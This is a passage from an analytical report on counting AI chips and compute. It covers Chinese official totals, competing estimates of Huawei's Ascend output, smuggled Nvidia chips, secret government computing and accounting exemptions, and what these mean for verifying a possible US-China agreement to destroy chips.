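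It is also unclear which machines the total covers. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports a speech in which a vice-minister gave figures of 788 EFlops and 10.85 million standard server racks. He specified that the racks were in computing centers in use, but didn't say the same of the EFlops. The plan's notes define which companies its revenue, investment and research figures cover, but not what its computing power figure covers. Outsiders can't tell whether the total includes companies' private servers or Chinese-owned chips abroad, or when it stops counting old chips.

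A count of installed chips doesn't show how much they are used. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) finds that the use of AI computing centers varies widely, especially among those built by local governments or state-owned investors.

Local totals have the same problems. Lian (2026) writes that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125,000 petaflops of computing power, 96% of it intelligent. The intelligent part is about 120 EFlops, or 7.5% of the national total at the end of 2025 if both figures use the same definition. The article doesn't state the numerical precision, and it presents the growth as a success of local policy, so the city has a reason to report a large number. Still, a reliable set of local totals would show roughly where China's AI chips are.

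The ministry probably knows more than it publishes. It plans more automated monitoring of computing power and a national platform that connects computing facilities. Such a system would need data on individual sites, which the government could use to produce a much better count than 2,185 EFlops.

### The American counterpart

The US government doesn't appear to publish a national total of AI computing power. The closest official figures are for electricity use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds, estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, but this covers every kind of computing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with very large AI computing clusters. The reports would have gone to the government, not the public, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind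 the proposal in January 2025.

Analysts therefore have an official total of computing power to start from for China, but not for the United States. China's industry ministry could make its total much more useful by stating the numerical precision used and listing the facilities covered, without revealing any company's output.

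## Estimating what is not reported: Huawei's output and smuggled chips

Huawei, by far the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, does not publish how many it sells or what it earns from them. Smugglers also bring an unknown number of Nvidia chips into China. Analysts estimate Huawei's output and the number of smuggled chips from factory capacity, stockpiles of parts, press reports and criminal cases, and their results vary far more than estimates for American companies.

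### What Huawei publishes

Huawei is unlisted but publishes an annual report, and the accounting firm KPMG audits its accounts. Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, about $126 billion, and a net profit of 68 billion yuan. Its announcement gives no figures for the AI business, stating, for example, that computing "continued to seize opportunities in AI".

Ascend chips probably fall mostly within Huawei's ICT infrastructure segment, which also includes telecom networks. According to TrendForce, the segment's revenue rose 2.6% in 2025 to 375 billion yuan, an increase of about $1.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 350,000 more Ascends in 2025 than in 2024. At an illustrative price of $8,000 each, those extra chips would be worth $2.8 billion, twice the segment's growth. Sales of network equipment may have fallen, or many of the chips may have gone to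 Huawei's own cloud business without any outside sale. The segment total is not enough to choose between these explanations.

Price matters as much for estimating Huawei's output as it does for Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a rare revenue figure for 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which would mean $8,000 per chip. But Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the best of the new models, and at that price $12 billion would buy only 600,000 chips.

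Huawei released one partial count in September 2026. Its *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) gives more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs deployed. A SuperPoD links many chips so closely that they work as one computer. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes these systems as built on the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025. If each has 384 chips, like the CloudMatrix 384 system that Huawei introduced that year, they contain at least 384,000 of the 910C chips. The true total should be higher because the count leaves out chips in ordinary servers, but it could be lower if some customers bought smaller versions.

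Huawei's other claims are harder to use. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman, said that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures or market shares. Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share in China is hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Since Nvidia's official sales of AI chips to China have nearly stopped, Huawei wouldn't have to sell many chips to be ahead. Xu also said that Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports, which is more useful because it means nearly all Ascends are probably in China.

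### Two years of competing estimates

The 910B and 910C account for nearly all of Huawei's Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025. The 910B has one large processor die, and the 910C combines two. Epoch AI gathered the published estimates of Huawei's output, shown here with the chips' approximate computing power.

| | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | | | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | | 70,000 |
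| 36kr, a Chinese technology news site | 400,000 | | 140,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | | 160,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 | 50,000 | 180,000 |
| **2025** | | | |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for both models | | 70,000–160,000 |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 | 230,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
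| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Except for Epoch AI's own figures, the last column counts a 910B as 0.35 H100e and a 910C as 0.78. These ratios follow from Epoch AI's assumptions about speed. Published speeds range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the 910B and from 780 to 800 trillion for the 910C. Epoch AI doubles them to get 8-bit speeds, which is an assumption for the 910C because it has no published 8-bit rating.

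Some of the estimates differ only because they count different chips. Bloomberg's 300,000 covers only the 910C, so it doesn't conflict with Bernstein's total of 700,000. But SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei made more than twice as many 910Cs as Bloomberg does. Bernstein's total is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but its estimate of computing power is 30% lower because it counts fewer 910Cs, the faster model.

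Timing could also explain part of the difference between estimates. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, so the Ascends finished in 2025 would have started as wafers between roughly May 2024 and April 2025. An analyst counting wafers would therefore get a different total for the year from one counting shipments, especially while production was growing quickly.

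### Dies from Taiwan, memory from Korea

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is so low because it counts only chips made entirely within China, leaving out those Huawei made with its large stock of foreign parts.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. The analyst Lennart Heim puts the number at about 3 million, which would be enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers finished Nvidia chips and doesn't include the TSMC dies.

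The TSMC dies could have covered everything Huawei made in those two years. SemiAnalysis's counts imply that Huawei used about 550,000 dies in 2024 and 1.46 million in 2025, or 2 million in total, which would leave some 900,000 TSMC dies in stock before packaging losses. Only a small share of the Ascends sold in 2025 would have needed Chinese dies, so 200,000 isn't an absurd figure for them.

The explanation works only if the Commerce Department looked at the dies and ignored the memory. China made very little high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so a count of chips with no foreign parts would have been far below 200,000. Patel and colleagues also reject the figure itself, arguing that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies a year with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. The figure warrants some caution because the department administers the export controls, and a low figure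 makes them look effective.

The right definition depends on the question. An analyst forecasting what Huawei can make after its stockpile runs out needs to count only the dies made in China. The origin of the dies does not matter for an estimate of China's compute stock, because a 910C with TSMC dies does the same work as one with SMIC dies. The TSMC dies can also mislead someone working from TSMC's accounts, because TSMC presumably booked them as ordinary sales to whichever company placed the order, and the accounts would not show that they ended up with Huawei.

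The stockpiles also set an upper limit on the estimates. Patel and colleagues calculate that China acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. SemiAnalysis's production figures for 2024 and 2025, counted in dies, equal about 1 million 910Cs. Huawei could therefore have made about one and a half times that number from imported parts, but probably not three times. The stockpiles don't help in judging the lower estimates, because some of the parts may be unused.

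### Forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and builds the total up from the memory available for each model:

| Model | Chips | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Remaining Samsung stock, plus memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
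| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total equals about 880,000 H100e. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but computing power rises by only two thirds because the new 950 has smaller dies and is considerably slower than the 910C in 8-bit operations, running at about half the speed of an H100.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had expected much less. They forecast that the foreign memory would run out by the end of that year and that Chinese memory would suffice for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They considered whether Huawei could use slower memory, but dismissed it as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale. Huawei used it anyway, in a chip that specializes in processing the user's prompt, a stage that depends less on fast memory. This design decision accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate.

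A Bloomberg report from the same month implies that Huawei would make at most a million chips in 2026, below the higher figure of 1.5 million. It said Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs that year and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs would take 1.2 million and leave 400,000 for other models. Epoch AI's mix needs about 3 million dies, although those in the 950 are smaller. Bloomberg's research arm called the report unconfirmed, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

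The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million matches Epoch AI's, but the two aren't fully independent. Epoch AI took the 750,000 950PRs from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the Journal also reported what Huawei expects to ship. If Huawei misses its target, both figures will be too high.

### Whether the interval for 2025 is too narrow

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Among the other published estimates, only SemiAnalysis's falls within that interval. Bernstein's is about 400,000, and the Commerce Department's is no more than 160,000.

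Epoch AI can defend leaving out some of these estimates, since the Commerce Department may have counted something different and Bloomberg counted only one chip model. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because it publishes far more detail than the others, whose estimates are known mainly from press reports.

Bernstein's estimate is harder to dismiss because it covers the same two models in the same year. Bloomberg's estimate of 300,000 910Cs is also close to Bernstein's 350,000, and both are about half of SemiAnalysis's figure. An interval that gave Bernstein's estimate a reasonable chance of being right would have to start below 400,000.

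Epoch AI's interval for 2024, 130,000 to 240,000 H100e, extends about 30% to either side of its estimate of 180,000. Its interval for 2025 extends only about 16%, although Epoch AI observes that the sources disagree more about 2025. The narrower range seems to cover the uncertainty that remains if SemiAnalysis is roughly right about the number of 910Cs, but to leave out most of the chance that SemiAnalysis is wrong.

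Huawei's SuperPoD count doesn't show which estimate of 910C production is right. Bloomberg's and Bernstein's figures, plus the 50,000 from 2024, imply 350,000 to 400,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis's imply about 700,000. Huawei made more during 2026, so all three estimates are compatible with the SuperPoD count's minimum of 384,000 in September.

### How smuggled chips distort both counts

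An Nvidia chip smuggled into China has usually been sold legally first. Nvidia or a server maker sells it to a company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore and records the revenue. A broker then moves it to China, where no company reports the purchase. An analyst working from the accounts will therefore count the chip in the stock outside China and omit it from China's.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI has compiled 12 cases of alleged diversion from indictments and investigative reporting, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power:

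- US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e.

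Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. But journalists and prosecutors surely haven't found every case.

### Epoch AI's diversion estimate

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it starts from the known cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

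smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is accurate ÷ share detected

A simplified calculation counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others, which gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median for reporting accuracy is 80%, which lowers this to about 153,000. Its median assumption that a quarter of all smuggling has been detected raises the total to about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

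The detection rate has by far the largest effect on the estimate. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a 10% rate and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method is only slightly wider, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. There is no direct evidence for the rate, which Epoch AI bases partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. These analogies are loose, and Epoch AI gives the plausible range as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another.

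### Epoch AI's resale estimate

The resale estimate starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. Selling them there isn't illegal, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

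Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, and dividing by that share gives about 144,000 smuggled chips. For 2025 it allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months.

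This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakness is the estimate of sales per dealer, where the high end of the range is nearly 60 times the low end. A few very large dealers could make up most of the market, and a reporter calling shops would be unlikely to learn their volumes.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and gets a median of 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because Epoch AI averages random draws from each estimate. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They mostly seem to be, since a wrong guess about the detection rate has little to do with a wrong guess about the number of dealers. Five cases appear on both lists, but they involve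 few chips. The Supermicro servers are a bigger concern, because some of them may also be among the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China.

### Earlier estimates

Epoch AI took much of its resale method from Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year.

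The gap is wider in computing power, at 103,000 H100e for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI. CNAS assumed about a third of the chips were older A100s, while Epoch AI assumes about a sixth were. The mix of chips also matters for 2025, when Epoch AI thinks about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025 from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, differs from Epoch AI's partly because ChinaTalk assumed more Hoppers.

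These three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused the CNAS ranges for dealers and their sales. If the typical dealer sold half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three would be too high.

### The effect on each side's stock

Smuggling can more than double China's stock of AI computing power, but it barely changes the stock elsewhere. The table starts from a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and about 1.15 million in China, based on Epoch AI's figures for Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia's official sales.

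| Smuggled chips | China's stock | Everyone else's stock | Ratio | Smuggled share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 million | 18.9 million | 16 to 1 | 0% |
| 290,000 | 1.4 million | 18.6 million | 13 to 1 | 20% |
| 660,000 | 1.8 million | 18.2 million | 10 to 1 | 36% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 17.3 million | 6 to 1 | 58% |

Within this range, smuggling matters far more than the dispute about Huawei's output. Replacing Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's 2025 output with Bernstein's would lower the estimate of China's stock by about 130,000 H100e, while the low and high smuggling estimates differ by 1.3 million H100e.

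The table covers only chips inside China. US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and Epoch AI leaves these out of its estimate. Some of the Megaspeed chips could be among these if they never left Southeast Asia.

If the Chinese industry ministry's total for the end of 2025 measures 16-bit operations, it exceeds the computing power from known sources by about 450,000 H100e. Smuggled chips could account for that difference, which is within Epoch AI's interval for them, but this is a weak check because the chips' owners may prefer not to report them.

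## Government and classified computing

Unlike the companies described so far, the US government has no shareholders to report to. How much it discloses about its AI chips depends on whether it owns or rents them and whether the machine containing them is secret.

### Published supercomputers

The Department of Energy describes the supercomputers at its national laboratories in detail. The most powerful is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips for El Capitan, each combining a CPU and a GPU in one package.

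Even this count is slightly uncertain. A separate profile of the machine, *El Capitan*, lists four chips per node, or linked computer, so the laboratory's total of 11,520 nodes would contain 46,080 chips. The latest ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers lists El Capitan with 11.34 million cores, which is 45,000 chips at 252 cores each. The laboratory may have added nodes without updating every figure on its page. The counts differ by about 3%, much less than the error in any revenue-based estimate.

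El Capitan is in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility. According to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*, it mainly runs classified work for the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, and a sister machine, Tuolumne, handles unclassified research. El Capitan's existence, location and size are public, although most of its work is secret.

The Energy Department's El Capitan supercomputer uses MI300A chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 on paper, so it has the computing power of about 45,000 H100s. Oracle delivered more than six times as many GPUs to its cloud customers in a single quarter. The department also runs Frontier and Aurora, the third and fourth fastest supercomputers in the world, but these machines together hardly change an estimate of US-aligned compute.

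### Rented capacity and classified regions

Agencies also rent computing power or pay for access to AI models. The government publishes the value of most unclassified contracts, but usually not the number of chips, because the supplier sells hours of use or answers from a model and decides which chips to run them on.

A contract's value still sets a rough limit on how much computing it can buy. At the rents assumed earlier for CoreWeave, $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, a $200 million contract would rent at most 11,400 Hoppers or 7,600 Blackwells for a year. The number would be lower if the contract also covered software and staff.

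Less is public about classified systems. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions, or groups of data centers, for the Secret and Top Secret data of intelligence agencies and the military. Both companies advertise these regions but don't publish how many AI chips they contain. A 50-megawatt region full of AI chips would hold about 43,000 H100e, nearly as much as El Capitan, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 864 H100e per megawatt for a large Blackwell site.

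### Three legal exemptions

Three US provisions keep national security information out of public accounts. They differ in whom they cover and whether outsiders can tell that someone has used them.

| Provision | Who can use it | Public sign of its use |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 171 and 0-6 | Companies that file with the SEC | An agency's statement, filed in place of the missing information |
| Section 13(b)(3)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act | Anyone acting on an agency head's written directive | None |
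| Federal accounting standard SFFAS 56 | Federal agencies | None |

Rule 0-6 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, bars companies from including classified information in any report they file with the SEC. Rule 171, listed under the same title on eCFR, is the matching rule for share offerings. The company must first show the information to the agency concerned, then file a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that the agency hasn't yet decided.

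A reader who found such a statement would know that information was missing. Under the rules, a company can only omit information, not replace it with a false figure. If an agency classified the value of one contract, the company would leave out that value but would presumably still count the money in its total revenue.

A chip seller would seldom need these rules to hide a government customer, since ordinary accounting rules already let it leave customers unnamed. The lack of an agency statement in Nvidia's filings would therefore be weak evidence that Nvidia doesn't sell chips for classified use.

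**The book-keeping exemption.** US securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls. In the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, Congress made an exception for anyone cooperating with the head of an agency responsible for national security. The current text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, sets these conditions:

- The agency head must issue a specific written directive, under authority from the president, that sets out the facts of the case.
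- The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.
- The agency must keep a file of its directives and send a summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees every October 1.

In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence a role in waiving SEC rules for companies, through the White House's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). Kopecki (2006) reported in BusinessWeek's *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules* that the White House declined to say whether any president had ever used this power. The magazine could not identify a company that had benefited.

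The exemption covers only the duties to keep accurate books and maintain controls. Kopecki described it more broadly, as excusing companies from their usual accounting and disclosure obligations. The text does not mention the duty to file annual and quarterly reports or the ban on securities fraud, which come from elsewhere in the law.

Still, a company with inaccurate books could easily publish inaccurate accounts. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, told Kopecki that a company might use the exemption to hide an investment, such as a plant it had built in Iraq. A cloud company could in principle hide a data center in the same way. A later clause forbids knowingly falsifying a company's books. The exemption's wording doesn't cover that clause, though a court might decide that Congress meant it to. Outsiders can't tell how much the exemption matters, because agencies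 keep the directives in their own files and send even the two committees only a yearly summary.

**The accounting standard for agencies.** The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) sets the rules for federal agencies' financial statements. FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018) lets agencies alter their public statements to protect classified information in three ways:

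1. An agency can move an amount to a different line without explanation, or omit a required disclosure, as long as its net result and net position stay the same. It could, for example, list a secret AI cluster under buildings instead of equipment.
2. An organization can disappear from one agency's accounts and appear in another's, even if this changes the net figures of both.
3. FASAB can issue further interpretations that allow other changes, including changes to the net figures. FASAB's *Classified Activities* describes one that only people with a security clearance and a need to know can read.

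Every agency must print the same sentence explaining that accounting standards allow such changes, and must not disclose whether it has made any. Some commenters on the draft wanted only the agencies that used the standard to say so. FASAB rejected this because readers could then compare agencies, or one agency's statements from year to year, and work out where the classified activity was.

FASAB argued that without the standard, agencies might have had to classify their entire financial statements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has long criticized government secrecy, objected that agencies could now misrepresent their spending. FAS's *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) adds that agencies must keep separate, accurate accounts for auditors with clearance.

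The standard mainly removes a way to check estimates of the government's chips. Analysts can check Microsoft's estimated chips against its capital expenditure, but they have no reliable public figure to compare with an estimate of the government's chips. The standard has little direct effect on chip counts, since analysts don't base them on federal accounts.

### Why sellers' totals still include secret chips

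When an intelligence agency buys Nvidia GPUs through a server maker, Nvidia records the revenue as it would for any other sale. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate therefore includes the agency's chips, even though outsiders don't know who has them.

For example, HPE built Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer with AMD's chips, so AMD reported the revenue from them in its data-center segment without naming the laboratory. AMD's total would have been the same if the laboratory had kept the machine secret.

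About a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold, or at least 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, has no named owner in Epoch AI's data. This share should include the GPUs that government agencies bought for themselves, along with those of many other buyers. Agencies therefore can't have bought many more than 3 million H100e from Nvidia, unless Epoch AI has assigned too many chips to the large cloud companies.

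The real number is probably far lower. Epoch AI cites a report that Apple, which buys on a smaller scale than cloud companies, paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for GB300 racks. If agencies paid similar prices, 3 million H100e, or about 1.2 million Blackwells, would have cost $61 billion to $66 billion, not counting buildings or power equipment. Spending that large would be hard to hide even in the highly aggregated totals the government publishes for classified activities.

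The total can include secret chips that outsiders can't detect. If an agency bought 100,000 Blackwells in one quarter at the GB300 price, the purchase would add about $4 billion to $5 billion to Nvidia's revenue, or roughly 4% of data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter. Outsiders would see slightly higher sales and attribute the increase to demand from cloud companies.

The total also doesn't show where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Revenue figures can't reveal a group that size, or even one of 16,000 chips.

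### Where the argument breaks down

The ceiling depends on three assumptions: that the government buys its chips from companies that report the sales, that analysts can tell those chips from a cloud company's own, and that the government doesn't take over chips after they are sold.

**Custom chips.** An agency could design its own accelerator and pay a foundry to make it. No chip designer would report a sale, and the order would appear only in the foundry's revenue, at the much lower price of manufacturing alone. If TSMC earned as much per chip as it does from a Blackwell, roughly $2,600 to $4,500, an order for 500,000 chips would bring in $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion, or 1% to 2% of its 2025 revenue. TSMC described the accelerator share of that revenue only as a "high-teens percent", which is too vague to reveal such an order. A foundry that works mainly for the government might publish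 even less.

A secret government program to build custom accelerators would need hundreds of skilled engineers, years of work and scarce high-bandwidth memory. Commercial chips are good enough that an agency would need a strong reason not to buy them. Large numbers of secret custom accelerators therefore seem unlikely, but company accounts provide little evidence either way.

If Amazon installs GPUs in a classified region, it still owns them. Nvidia's revenue includes them, and so does Amazon's capital expenditure. Trainium chips there would presumably be part of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon said had landed. The world total and the US-aligned total would both count these chips correctly, because both depend on ownership.

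An estimate of Amazon's commercial capacity would be too high, as would a ceiling on government use that counted only chips without a named owner. The five largest cloud companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it serves classified customers.

In a crisis, the US government could require cloud companies to give its work priority, which could give it access within weeks to far more computing power than it had bought in years. US law already lets the president put some orders ahead of others for national defense. Because no chips would be sold, the change would not show up in chip sellers' revenue or the cloud companies' capital expenditure.

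Sellers' totals therefore limit how many chips the US government can have bought in secret. In an emergency, however, the government could use any chips within reach of American law, and that stock may matter more to a foreign government worried about a sudden military project.

The book-keeping exemption could also weaken the ceiling if a chip seller used it to leave secret sales out of its published revenue. Comparing Nvidia's revenue with TSMC's would probably not expose this, because the ratio would stay steady if Nvidia omitted the same small share of sales every quarter. But Nvidia would have to account for the money it received, and underreporting sales would mislead its shareholders. Nothing public suggests that Nvidia or any other chip seller has done this.

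### Chinese state systems and the TOP500

China's government has disclosed less about its supercomputers in recent years than the US government has. The main public list of supercomputers, the TOP500, comes out every June and November and depends on results that the machines' owners submit. It ranks the machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers, a more precise format than AI developers usually need.

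China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. By then, the United States had restricted exports to a supercomputing center in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon. Outsiders learned of two very fast Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing research. The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-3. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit results.

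The Top500 list still lacked new Chinese entries in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*. A year later, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced that LineShine, a previously unlisted machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, had overtaken El Capitan by more than 20%. LineShine runs entirely on 40,960 Chinese-made CPUs, with no GPUs.

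One possible reason for the change is that the United States has little left to restrict. Tom's Hardware notes that LineShine doesn't depend on Western parts and that its developers reportedly used no public money, which makes disclosure less politically risky. An analyst quoted there was more surprised by China's decision to submit the machine than by its speed. The government could decide not to submit the next one.

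LineShine's first place is a poor guide to its AI computing power. On a benchmark that mixes high- and low-precision numbers and is closer to AI work, it reached 7.92 exaflops, compared with El Capitan's 16.7. If that ratio held for AI in general, LineShine would equal about 21,000 H100e. A count of AI chips would leave it out because it contains no accelerators.

The machine also shows that a state computing center can obtain tens of thousands of custom processors without any public record of a sale. The center doesn't name the processor's designer. Jon Peddie Research attributes it to Huawei, but nobody has confirmed this or identified the foundry.

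The number of listed machines is no better as a measure. The United States had 162 systems on the June 2026 list and China had 30 (hpc.ipb.ac.rs, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026). The next edition had no change in the top ten and only 27 new systems (TOP500, 2026). Large AI data centers are mostly missing from the list, since their owners gain little by submitting results. Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine in the top ten owned by a cloud company, and it has been there for years while Microsoft has bought hundreds of thousands of newer GPUs.

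Huawei doesn't publish its chip revenue, so outsiders can't see how many AI chips it sells in total, let alone how many go to the Chinese military and intelligence agencies. Estimates of Huawei's output still put a ceiling on those purchases, though a looser one than reported revenue would. SemiAnalysis bases its estimate partly on the supply of dies and memory, which go into Ascend chips regardless of who buys them. If the Chinese military bought 50,000 H100e of Ascends in 2025, they should be included in Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 H100e for that year.

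This ceiling is much less precise than the American one. Bernstein's estimate of Huawei's output for the same year is about 130,000 H100e lower than Epoch AI's, a gap more than twice the size of that hypothetical purchase. Smuggled Nvidia chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates them at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and that range doesn't show how many reached military users. The industry ministry's national total doesn't help, because the ministry hasn't said whether it includes military machines.

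## What unequal disclosure means for an agreed count

A chip count that is good enough for a research database may still be too rough for a treaty. In mutual accounting, two states establish and accept a count of each other's AI chips, so the count has to be accurate enough for the limit in question and both governments have to believe it.

The simplest agreement under discussion would have the United States and China each destroy a fixed share of their AI chips once AI reaches a certain capability level. Watching chips being destroyed is easier than checking what a running chip is doing. Advocates concede that a broader agreement would be better, because it could leave chips available for safety research or ordinary business. Even the simple version requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other started with.

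### The dispute over 5%

Some advocates think it will probably be easy for each country's intelligence services to estimate the other's chip count to within about 5%. They don't expect governments to hide chips until late in the process, so they think ordinary business records will exist for most of the stock. Governments could also improve the estimates by showing each other evidence during the negotiations. These advocates consider a 5% margin of error small enough for a minimal agreement.

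Skeptics find this plausible but wouldn't rely on it. They point out that two published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about half, and they doubt that intelligence services will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. They also think China could reasonably distrust records from American chip makers, as the United States could distrust records from Chinese ones. These problems get harder to solve if the negotiators are in a hurry.

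The Huawei example is weaker than it looks, because SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates don't cover the same chip models. Estimates that cover the same models differ by about 30% in computing power. Public disagreement is also weak evidence of what a government knows from intercepted messages or informants.

Smuggled chips are a stronger objection, because their sellers have been hiding them for years. Epoch AI estimates that they make up between a fifth and more than half of China's stock. The Chinese buyers presumably know what they own, but Washington would need access to their records.

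Beijing is probably much closer than Washington to being able to count the other side's computing power to within 5%. Epoch AI's public model of Nvidia's sales was off by only about 7% in computing power, and an intelligence service with a server maker's order book could do better. Amazon's own chips are harder to count, as Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate showed. To reach the same accuracy, Washington would need sources inside China far better than anything public.

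### The arithmetic of destruction

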